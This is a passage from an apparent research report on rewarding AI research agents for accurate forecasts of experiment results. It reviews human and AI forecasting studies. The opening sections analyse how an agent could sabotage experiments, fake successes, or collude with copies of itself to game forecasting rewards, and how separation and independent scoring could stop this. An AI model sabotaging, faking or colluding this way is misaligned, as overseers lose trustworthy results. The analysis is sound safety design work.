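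The system that runs the experiment needs a reward too. A fixed reward gives it no reason to be careful, and a reward for successful results gives it a reason to fake them. Rewarding it when the forecast is right would recreate the conspiracy between the worker and the manager. Bacon and colleagues' condition on the total suggests a better arrangement. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster that says 0% loses 1 if the change works. If the experimenter gets 1 for each change that works, their combined reward is never higher for a failure than for a success, whatever the forecast. Even if the two shared their rewards perfectly, they would have no reason to sabotage a test. They would still have a reason to fake successes, so the third party that measures the score would have to be independent of both.

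That condition matters more for AI systems than for people, because the forecaster and the experimenter may well be copies of the same model. Copies can collude without communicating, since an experimenter that sees a proposal can work out what it would have forecast, and the forecaster's answer will probably be close to that. Sealing the forecast, as Armstrong and O'Rorke propose, would therefore hide less from a copy than from a different system.

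Whether copies would conspire depends partly on how developers train them. If every reward updates a shared set of weights, and the training algorithm gives the experimenter's actions credit for the forecaster's score, training will reinforce sabotage just as it would in a single agent. If the algorithm credits the forecaster's score only to the forecaster's own actions, training won't directly reinforce sabotage, but the model might still learn from forecasting that accurate predictions are good, and act on that when it runs experiments. Neither Hudson nor Bacon and colleagues study this question. In Hudson's simulation, slightly different versions of one model did compete effectively, so models with shared origins don't always cooperate. Using models from different developers would reduce the risk further, but the experimenter would be less familiar with the proposer's methods.

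The cleanest form of separation is to have the agent forecast experiments that other people have already run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several kinds of training lead to accurate forecasts if each update treats the outcome as fixed, as it is for a completed experiment. But the agent will eventually run its own experiments, and Hudson lists this shift among the ways a model might come to manipulate outcomes without any training signal that rewards manipulation. A model trained on historical data might learn simply to maximise its score, and start to exploit its influence only once it has some. It might also learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever version scores best without asking why.

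A laboratory that can't manage full separation could let the agent write the code but freeze it before the forecast, then use the laboratory's own scripts to launch the run and compute the benchmark score. The agent could then spoil an experiment only by writing a bad program. To detect this, the laboratory could ask an independent forecaster for two probabilities of success, one from a description of the proposed change and one after reading the program. If the first is 50% and the second is 5%, the problem is probably in the program, not the idea, and the laboratory could send the program back for repair before running it. The check would miss any flaw the forecaster overlooks, whether the agent hid it or also failed to notice it.

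## How well do scientists predict experimental results, including their own?

Rewarding forecasts achieves little if nobody can predict the experiments, and an independent forecaster must be able to tell promising changes from poor ones to catch a sabotaged program. Most evidence on how predictable experiments are comes from human scientists, who forecast replications of published work moderately well and new experiments less reliably. Researchers in charge of clinical trials who forecast their own results did no better on average than if they had always said 50%.

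Studies of human forecasters usually report the Brier loss, (p − y)², which is 1 minus the Brier reward. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25.

### From contract to price to settlement

A replication repeats a published experiment with new participants, following the original method as closely as possible. Since 2012, economists and psychologists have run prediction markets on the results of replications, a small-scale version of Hanson's proposal for betting on science.

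The organisers first define a successful replication, usually as an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no effect.) They then give each trader money, typically $50, along with the original paper and the replication plan. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays a fixed amount if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the contract pays $1, someone who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating will gain on average by buying at any price below 70 cents. The price therefore settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs, and people read it as a probability. This reading is approximate, partly because traders who bet more money move the price further. After the replication, the organisers apply the success rule and pay out.

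With only a few dozen traders, there may be nobody to take the other side of a bet. The organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, give the formula for one such market, in which each contract pays 100 points:

price = 100 × e^(s/b) / (1 + e^(s/b)).

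Here s is the number of contracts the program has sold minus those it has bought back, and b, which was 50, sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. The price starts at 50. To move it to 70, a trader has to buy about 42 contracts for about 2,550 points. If the event happens, the trader makes a profit of about 1,680 points, and otherwise loses the 2,550. The profit is 5,000 × ln(0.7/0.5), a constant times the improvement in the logarithmic score from 50% to 70%, so this is Hanson's market scoring rule again.

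Each trader had 10,000 points, worth $25, for 22 such markets. A trader whose belief was correct would earn about $1 on average by moving a price from 50 to 70, and could afford only three such trades. Traders therefore had to concentrate on the few contracts where they disagreed most with the price.

### Results for replications

In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 findings from four replication projects in psychology, economics and the wider social sciences. The forecasters in each project first answered a survey, estimating the probability that each finding would replicate, and then traded in prediction markets for ten days to two weeks. If a price of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 73% of the findings. The average survey answer was right about 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

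The markets and surveys also had similar squared errors. Gordon (2019) gives an average Brier loss of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. A forecaster who knew only that about half of the findings replicated would have had a loss of 0.25. The Brier reward would be 0.81 for the markets and 0.75 for that forecaster.

Prices were generally too high, averaging 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated. Only three of the 31 findings priced as likely to fail replicated, but about a third of those priced as likely to succeed failed. Some of those failures may be false negatives. In two of the projects, the replications had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and a lower chance if the original paper had exaggerated a real effect.

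Prices quickly came to reflect most of what the traders knew. About 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour of trading, and towards the end the error fluctuated without consistently improving.

Later projects have done about as well or slightly worse. *SCORE*, a DARPA-funded programme, collected forecasts for 3,000 social science papers in two ways, and *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the two methods on 37 replications. Replication Markets, a prediction market, was right about 73% of the time, and repliCATS, which had small groups discuss each paper before giving probabilities, was right about 68% of the time. Both had an AUC of 0.76. AUC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

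*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports how well markets and a survey predicted whether well-known psychology findings would replicate when students at the University of Hong Kong repeated the studies. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. The markets' Brier loss was 0.22, not much better than always saying 50%. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16, which shows how unstable results from such small samples are.

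### A market on new hypotheses

A research agent usually tests something new, so the market that Viganola and colleagues ran for another DARPA programme is a closer comparison. Its traders forecast whether 22 hypotheses about when groups innovate would be supported in tests that other researchers were about to run in a large online game. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under a specified alternative.

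The 39 traders predicted the results badly. The data supported only six of the 22 hypotheses, while the average price was 58%, and prices were on the right side of 50% for 11 hypotheses. The average Brier loss, calculated from the published prices, was 0.275, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Neither the final prices nor the survey answers had a statistically significant correlation with the outcomes, though prices averaged over the second half of trading did somewhat better.

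Viganola and colleagues point out that forecasters of a replication can see the original p-value, whereas a new hypothesis has none. They also note that, with only 22 hypotheses, their study had about a 50% chance of detecting, at their strict threshold, a correlation as strong as in the earlier replication markets. In a different project, survey predictions of effect sizes in new studies correlated at 0.71 with the observed effects, so new experiments are not always this hard to predict.

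The survey in the DARPA project paid one randomly chosen participant $100 times their Brier reward on one randomly chosen hypothesis. The average forecast was still 54%, twice the rate at which the hypotheses were supported. Paying by a proper scoring rule can't give forecasters knowledge they lack.

The table compares the six projects. The last column shows how often a forecaster would have been right by always guessing the more common result, which is a generous baseline because nobody knows in advance which result will be more common.

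| Project | Findings | Success rate | Average price | Market right | Survey right | Always guessing the common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
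| Classic psychology studies | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| New hypotheses (DARPA) | 22 | 27% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 73% |

### Could a simple rule do as well?

Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* criticises the first of these projects, whose organisers had reported that the market was right 71% of the time. The project actually ran two markets, two years apart, and the first correctly predicted the outcome for 91% of its findings, the second for 53%. Predicting that every finding would fail to replicate would have been right 63% of the time, and the market's advantage over that rule was not statistically significant. Predicting success only if the original p-value was below 0.005 would also have been right 63% of the time.

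Predicting that every finding will fail to replicate works only where most findings fail, and it would have been right for about half of the 103 pooled findings. A rule based on the original p-value does better. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right for 73% of the findings, the same as the markets. Giving each finding in the first group a 74% chance of replicating and every other finding a 28% chance would have produced a Brier loss of 0.198, compared with the markets' 0.192. This comparison slightly favors the rule because the two percentages come from the same findings, though the cutoff came from an earlier proposal.

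Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, writes that a simple p-value model and simple programs that analyse a paper's text each do nearly as well as the markets, but make different predictions. If each method uses different information, a combination ought to beat them all, and he thinks 80–90% accuracy should be possible. But someone on the same project wrote in a comment under the Replication Index post that no combination had yet beaten roughly 70%, and that in early results the markets' starting prices, which came from p-values, were doing at least as well as the final ones.

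According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), none of the three automated methods in the SCORE programme consistently predicted which claims would replicate, but the human forecasts were reasonably accurate. One of the automated methods was a prediction market in which only bots traded.

A laboratory would want to subtract a baseline like the p-value rule from an agent's score. Traders in the replication markets improved on that rule by only about 0.006 per finding, so if the organisers had paid only for improvement, they would have had very little to reward. For a research agent, the equivalent of the p-value is the size of the gain in a pilot run, together with how much the benchmark varies from run to run.

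Luck also makes it hard to compare forecasters on samples this small. Suppose the baseline is 50% and a forecaster correctly gives every event a 70% chance. The baseline-relative score is 0.16 when the event happens and −0.24 when it doesn't, so it averages 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.18. The forecaster needs about 84 independent events before the expected gain is twice its standard error. None of the six projects in the table had half that many, though the one with 40 psychology findings came close.

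### Who forecasts well, and what averaging adds

Prediction surveys cover many more new experiments than the markets do. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked economists and psychologists to forecast how much effort people would put into pressing buttons under 15 incentives, some financial and some psychological. According to VoxEU, the researchers first showed the experts the results of three benchmark treatments with different rates of pay, to give them a sense of how strongly effort responds to pay. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 forecast every treatment.

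The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual experts. Part of the reason is arithmetic. For any set of forecasts of the same event,

average squared error = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of their forecasts. In general, the average forecast's squared error is never higher than the forecasters' average squared error, and the gap is largest when they disagree most. The average forecast beats nearly every forecaster, as it did here, only if their errors are also largely independent, so that they cancel.

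Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. In the replication surveys, respondents gave findings a 61% chance of replicating on average, but only 49% replicated, and adding respondents would not have corrected that. Averaging can also make forecasts less extreme than they should be. Gordon and colleagues reduced the error by rounding each survey answer to yes or no and using the share of yes votes as the forecast. They also averaged only the quarter of respondents whose answers varied most across findings, which cut the Brier loss from 0.205 to 0.181 and did better than the market. Respondents who give every finding about the same chance do little to separate the findings that will replicate from those that won't.

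In the button-pressing experiment, forecasters' academic rank, citations and field had no relation to their accuracy. An earlier version, DellaVigna and Pope (2017), compares the experts with PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample. Experts as a group forecast the amount of effort better than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which a laboratory needs to do when deciding which change to try first.

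The results hold up on a larger scale. DellaVigna and the economist Eva Vivalt helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and other people forecast the results before they come out. In *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), they analyse all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts, and compare forecasts with outcomes for the 66 projects that had results. Forecasters overestimated effects, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, and expertise in the field of the study made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The platform now lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions.

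Among the DARPA traders, too, neither self-rated expertise nor an academic job was related to accuracy in the survey. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) asked groups of experts and novices to judge claims from Covid-19 preprints, and concluded that some such judgements may not require expertise. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports that forecasters expected too much of an intervention that turned out to have no effect, and that information about a pilot did not change their minds. Those who called themselves experts in the area were the most resistant to news that the intervention didn't work.

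DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study accurately tended to forecast others accurately too, and they call a small, especially accurate group superforecasters. If forecasting skill lasts from one study to the next but can't be judged from credentials, scoring forecasts is the obvious way to identify good forecasters. A laboratory could use the scores to choose between research agents even if it never trained any agent on them.

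Whether practice makes people better forecasters is much less clear. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters on the platform was more accurate than the others, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so the difference could come from who joined the panel. Twardy describes the replication markets as one-off events that nobody could learn from. An AI system in training can make far more forecasts and check them against results than any of these people did, so the human results are weak evidence about what training could achieve.

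### Letting prices choose the experiments

A laboratory would use forecasts to decide which experiments to run, and at least one group of researchers has tried this with a market. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, covered 41 social science experiments published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. All had used participants from Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. The 162 traders, with $50 each, made 4,412 trades, knowing that the researchers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest.

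This rule alone would have distorted the market, because traders would have had no reason to bet on a study whose price seemed likely to end up in the middle, since its contract might never pay out. The researchers therefore used the randomisation described earlier for forecasts that guide decisions. They also replicated two studies drawn at random from the remaining 17, and multiplied the payments on those by 8.5, the inverse of each study's chance of being drawn. This required only two extra replications.

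Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest. The replications had on average 3.5 times as many participants as the original studies, so chance failures were less of a problem than in the early projects. Prices were clearly informative, but the design tested them where traders were most confident. It left out the 15 studies with middling prices, where forecasting is hardest and an experiment would teach the most. Replicating the low-priced group was also useful, because a laboratory that tested only the favourites would have missed the third of that group that held up.

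### Forecasting one's own experiments

Nearly all of these forecasters were predicting someone else's experiment. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the people in charge of 4,443 newly registered clinical trials to forecast their own trials, and received 740 replies. They asked for the probability that the main result would be statistically significant in favour of the treatment, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time. They also asked about serious side effects, but left out those answers because trials report side effects inconsistently. They stopped collecting data when about 100 trials had published a main result, so the number of trials differs by outcome.

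| Outcome | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

For the main result, the investigators' average loss was 0.25, the same as for always predicting 50%. But their AUC of 0.76 shows that they knew something about their trials. On this measure, they did as well as the forecasters in the SCORE programme did on replications. Murphy's breakdown of the Brier score helps to reconcile the two figures. With 43% of trials positive, the uncertainty term is about 0.245. Benjamin and colleagues put miscalibration at 0.064, so discrimination must have lowered the loss by about 0.06. The investigators' overconfidence therefore raised the loss by almost exactly as much as their knowledge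 lowered it. Correcting their probabilities might have reduced the loss to about 0.19, although that estimate is optimistic because it comes from the same 104 trials.

About a fifth of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a significant result, which is hard to justify even for someone optimistic about the treatment. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, so about one trial in five will miss it even if the treatment works exactly as assumed. An investigator who forecasts 90% or more has either forgotten this or is sure the effect is larger than the one used to plan the trial.

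The worst forecasts concerned recruitment and timing, which an investigator can do more about than whether a drug works. Forecasting from historical base rates alone would have given losses of 0.26 and 0.14 on these two questions, instead of 0.38 and 0.52. Having some control over an event evidently didn't make people good at predicting it. They also didn't use that control to make their forecasts come true, though they had no financial incentive to.

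Benjamin and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Only 17% of the investigators replied, and trials that report quickly may differ from those that don't. Nobody paid the investigators for accuracy, and their answers may have reflected hope or a wish to sound confident more than what they believed. Nearly all the forecasts were multiples of five, which suggests they did not think very hard about them. A reward for accuracy might remove some of this optimism, but the study can't show how much.

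Other clinical forecasters have not done much better. Benjamin and colleagues summarise one study in which cancer specialists predicted poorly whether trials would reach their main goal, and another in which neurologists predicted poorly how patients would fare in each arm of a trial. Both groups gave extreme and overconfident forecasts. In the neurology study, researchers taking part in the trials were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Optimism about a trial may therefore come from the profession's general faith in its treatments, so an independent forecaster would not necessarily correct it.

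Investigators planning a large phase 3 trial, which tests whether a treatment works well enough for general use, must state an expected effect in order to choose a sample size. Critics have long complained that these effects are unrealistically large, but a planned effect isn't the same as a forecast. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so an investigator who can recruit only 200 has to assume a large effect or give up the trial. Benjamin and colleagues use this point to argue against reading the plans as proof of optimism. A research agent could face a similar pressure if it had to predict a large gain to get computing time, which is a reason to record its forecast separately from its request for resources.

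A brain-imaging study published in 2020 by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues comes closer to a market on the traders' own work. Seventy teams analysed the same data to test the same nine hypotheses. Researchers traded in prediction markets on how many teams would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The markets overestimated these numbers, even when the traders had analysed the data themselves. Any one team could shift the outcome by only one seventieth, so the study provides little evidence about how people behave when they control the result.

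### How far the comparison goes

Traders in replication markets could not alter the replications. Chandrashekar and colleagues excluded anyone involved in running the studies, including one person who had signed up for the first round. The organisers of the first psychology market recruited partly through the mailing list of the group behind the replications, so not all of its traders were complete outsiders. Still, traders had to predict the results to profit. A research agent that runs its own experiment could also change the result to match its prediction, and the accuracy figures for these markets do not measure how often an agent would do that.

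The stakes were also tiny. In the DARPA survey, exaggerating a 70% belief to 100% would have reduced a participant's average payment by at most about one cent, because the organisers paid one person for one of 22 hypotheses. Such payments may be too small to motivate careful thought, and are too small to motivate fraud. Reinforcement learning, however, can change an agent's behaviour in response to small differences in score, whether or not the agent would consider them worth the effort.

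The replication forecasters also had easier questions. Someone had already run each experiment and reported a positive result, and a detailed plan described the second attempt. The organisers chose the findings, so no forecaster could pick only the easy ones. An agent that proposes a new training recipe has no earlier result or detailed plan like these to rely on, unless it has run a pilot. The DARPA market and the clinical trials are closer to its situation, and in both the forecasts were too optimistic and no more accurate than always predicting 50%. The button-pressing experiment is a better precedent for how a laboratory could address this, because the experts saw three benchmark results before making their forecasts.

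## How well do AI agents predict the results of their experiments?

Current AI models can often tell whether a change to a machine-learning program will help, and they can rank proposed changes well enough to be useful. Their stated probabilities are much less useful. Agents usually overestimate the chances that their own attempts will succeed, and they are poor at judging which of their forecasts to trust. None of the agents in the studies below was rewarded for accurate forecasts, so the results are only a baseline for what such training might achieve.

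### Direction and ranking

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested models on a setup very close to the running example. They took eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included identifying dog breeds and predicting New York taxi fares. For each task, they started with a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new programs. The same model wrote the code for every idea and ran it for at most 15 minutes. Three models did this for every task, which produced 288 ideas. The researchers dropped 19 because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

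The researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, to get failures as well as successes. These had to be proposals that a competent researcher might make, not sabotage. Five models then predicted the new score for each idea, given the task description, the current code and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented it. The researchers expressed each score change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on the same task, so that they could pool the tasks.

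| Model | R² | Right direction | Share of the best idea's gain | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

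R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that a straight line through the predictions and outcomes explains, so even the best model accounted for only about half of it. The fourth column estimates how much of the best idea's gain a laboratory would get, on average, by running only the idea with the highest prediction from a large batch. If predictions and outcomes follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, which is the square root of R², that share is r, with both gains measured from the average idea. These percentages are rough because they assume a bell curve, whereas most ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot.

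The 82% should also be compared with a baseline. When the researchers asked for ideas that would improve the score, 88% of Fable's did, as did 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi's. When they asked for ideas that would worsen it, 15% of Fable's, 15% of Astra's and 27% of Kimi's improved it anyway. Someone who knew only which request produced each idea would have predicted the direction correctly at most about 74% of the time. The predictors did not have this information, but Opus, Fable and Astra still beat 74%. The two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, did not. All five predicted more accurately when the researchers left out changes smaller than 0.25σ, whose sign may depend on how the data happened to be split.

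Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Accurate predictions on one task are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another. Some of the predictable gains also had little to do with research. In a task about which requests for a free pizza would succeed, one idea was to add a column showing whether the giver's username was known, which presumably reveals much of the answer. Opus predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ.

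Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of every measured change is noise and the highest R² a predictor could reach is unknown. The tasks were small and the competitions public, so the models' training data probably covers what works on them. The results may therefore not carry over to training a new language model.

In these tests, someone else chose what the models had to predict. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents wrote their own questions, so its design is very close to the scheme this report covers. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For every paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, it set a threshold for some statistic and gave the probability of passing it. It also ranked the five. Another model, which saw neither the forecasts nor the ranking, then ran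 all the experiments. A final rerun of the evaluation on a fresh machine determined the result, and 412 of the 415 proposals produced one.

The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals. The proposing agent had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, but neither seems to have helped. If a laboratory used the fresh copy's forecasts as the baseline, the agent would have earned roughly zero reward on average. Compared with a random pick, the agent's top-ranked experiment more often matched the one that three AI auditors valued most, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent wrote first.

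When agents write their own questions, their choice of threshold also affects how often the predicted event occurs. Among the experiments that the auditors judged sound, the predicted event occurred in 25% of those proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 52% of those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra and Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the other models usually compared the estimate itself, so the gap does not mean that the Claude models had better ideas. In one case, four agents proposed much the same test and got results that reviewers read as support for the hypothesis. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

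These results support separating forecasting from running the experiment. If a copy that has read only the proposal can forecast as well as the proposer, the laboratory loses little by taking the forecast from the copy. Bansal and colleagues also had two models implement each other's ideas on three tasks, and for 58 of 66 ideas the two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other. The exceptions were mostly due to vague instructions or to code that failed in one version. Some programs set their own time limit, stopped before training had finished and fell back on a trivial prediction. This was accidental, but a forecaster that benefits when an experiment fails might want such a failure.

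### Did the models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because for an actual change of 2σ, Opus predicted about 1.2σ and Kimi about 0.5σ. This is true, but an honest forecaster with incomplete information would also underestimate large changes. For example, a forecaster that has no idea which changes will work, and so predicts zero for all of them, underestimates every large change. Its predictions are still right on average if the changes average zero.

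For a reward, it is more useful to know how large the actual change is, on average, when a model predicts a change of a given size. The study's published figures are enough to calculate this, because the slope from regressing predictions on outcomes, multiplied by the slope from regressing outcomes on predictions, equals R². For Opus, R² is 0.49 and the first slope is 0.61, so the second is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When Opus predicted a gain 1σ larger, the actual gain was only about 0.8σ larger on average. The last column of the table gives the second slope for all five models. Every value is below 1, so by this measure the models exaggerated.

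The distinction matters for training because any proper score for a numerical prediction, such as the continuous ranked probability score, would push Opus to shrink its predictions by about a fifth. A designer who took the word "underestimate" literally and rewarded larger predictions would make them worse.

The same confusion may explain why a result from social science appears to be the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites work in which language models simulated participants in social-science experiments. The predicted effects correlated well with the measured ones but were systematically too large. This could easily be the same pattern measured from the other side.

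### Optimism about one's own attempts

Agents that forecast their own work are more clearly biased. In Smith's system, 32–61% of the scores fell inside the range the agent had predicted. In four of the five versions that included this prediction step, most of the misses fell below the range. In the fifth, which made the agent fill in a fixed worksheet, the misses were split evenly above and below it. The agent apparently did not have to say how confident it was in a range, so a hit rate of 50% is not a fault in itself, and the lopsided misses are better evidence of optimism.

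The agents' predictions did not become more accurate over a run, although most versions required the agent to compare each prediction with the result before making the next one. The version without that comparison had the lowest hit rate, 32%, so the comparison may have helped a little.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities, which makes the bias easier to measure. They gave coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. Before each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success, but it could not run anything. The table uses the Brier reward, where higher is better. The fifth column shows what a forecaster would have earned by always predicting the model's actual success rate.

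| Model | Tasks solved | Average advance forecast | Brier reward | Reward for always giving the success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

All three would have scored higher by saying 50% every time, which guarantees 0.75. Gemini was almost certain it would succeed on every task. The other two could partly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones, though the uncertainty is wide with only 100 tasks (the interval for GPT's AUC runs from 0.50 to 0.75). These models are several releases old, and programming tasks are not experiments. Still, a research agent has to write working code before its idea can succeed, so this kind of optimism would affect its forecasts too.

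Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested newer models on simulated data whose true structure he knew. Each agent received 700 months of investment returns and eight series that might help to predict them. It could build a forecasting model, and then it had to say whether that model would predict the next 360 months better than the average of past returns. In 110 of the datasets, the returns had no predictable pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol still claimed that its model would beat the average in 16% of these datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, the open-weight Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A standard regression test, corrected for trying nine candidate predictors, gave a false alarm in 8%.

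Opus and Terra detected more real relationships than the regression test, but they did so by accepting weaker evidence. In the datasets where one series explained 1% of the variance in returns, Opus claimed success 74% of the time and Terra 84%, against 56% for the test. When Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false alarms as each agent, the three commercial agents did no clearly better than the test, and Qwen did much worse. Liu's datasets contained at most one simple relationship, which suits a regression test, so agents might be more useful on messier data.

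### Do the stated probabilities carry information?

Liu also asked each agent for the probability that its model would beat the benchmark. The agent could not see the later months, so it had to forecast the result, which a separate program then determined.

When Opus claimed success, its mean stated probability was 59%, but its models beat the benchmark 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen. If each agent had given its mean probability for every claim, the Brier reward on those claims would have been about 0.73 for Opus, 0.71 for Sol, 0.68 for Terra and 0.71 for Qwen, all below the 0.75 that a 50% prediction always receives.

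Biased probabilities can still be informative if the higher ones go with more successes, but here they hardly did. Liu predicted which models would beat the benchmark, first from the agent's verdict alone and then from the verdict and the probability together. Adding the probability reduced the Brier loss by at most 0.005, and possibly not at all. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents in the main experiments, the agent claimed success exactly when it gave a probability of at least 50%, so the probability seems to have been the verdict in another form.

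*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in the natural sciences. The researchers wrote 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025, and gave them to 15 models without web access. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so random guessing on those would give an overall accuracy of roughly 10–13%. Specialists in the relevant subfields scored about 20%, which is within the models' range.

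The specialists could tell which of their answers to trust. The specialists and the models both rated, on a five-point scale, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more useful. The models did better on questions the specialists had rated as predictable, so some questions were easier for the models too, but their own ratings didn't identify them. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average, whereas asking them to write out their own background knowledge first usually lowered it. The newest models in this test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini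 3, so current ones may do better.

Kaddour and colleagues found little sign that agents' forecasts improve as the work goes on. They asked for new estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in the attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. For all three models, estimates made after reading the finished code separated successes from failures slightly less well than estimates made before any code existed, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Plausible-looking code may make agents more confident. In one example, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after the agent read the code, which then failed.

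In Bansal and colleagues' study, seeing the code helped the three strongest models, though most of the gains from extra context were within the margin of error. More reasoning helped them too. Opus's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. But the models were judging a change to a short program with a known score.

### Changing the forecast with a sentence

The easiest way to improve forecasts would be to ask for better ones. Liu added one sentence to the agent's instructions, telling it to claim success only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification it had tried. The sentence didn't name a particular test. Adding it nearly eliminated false claims but also removed many true ones.

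| Agent | False claims, no rule | False claims, 5% rule | Detections, no rule | Detections, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

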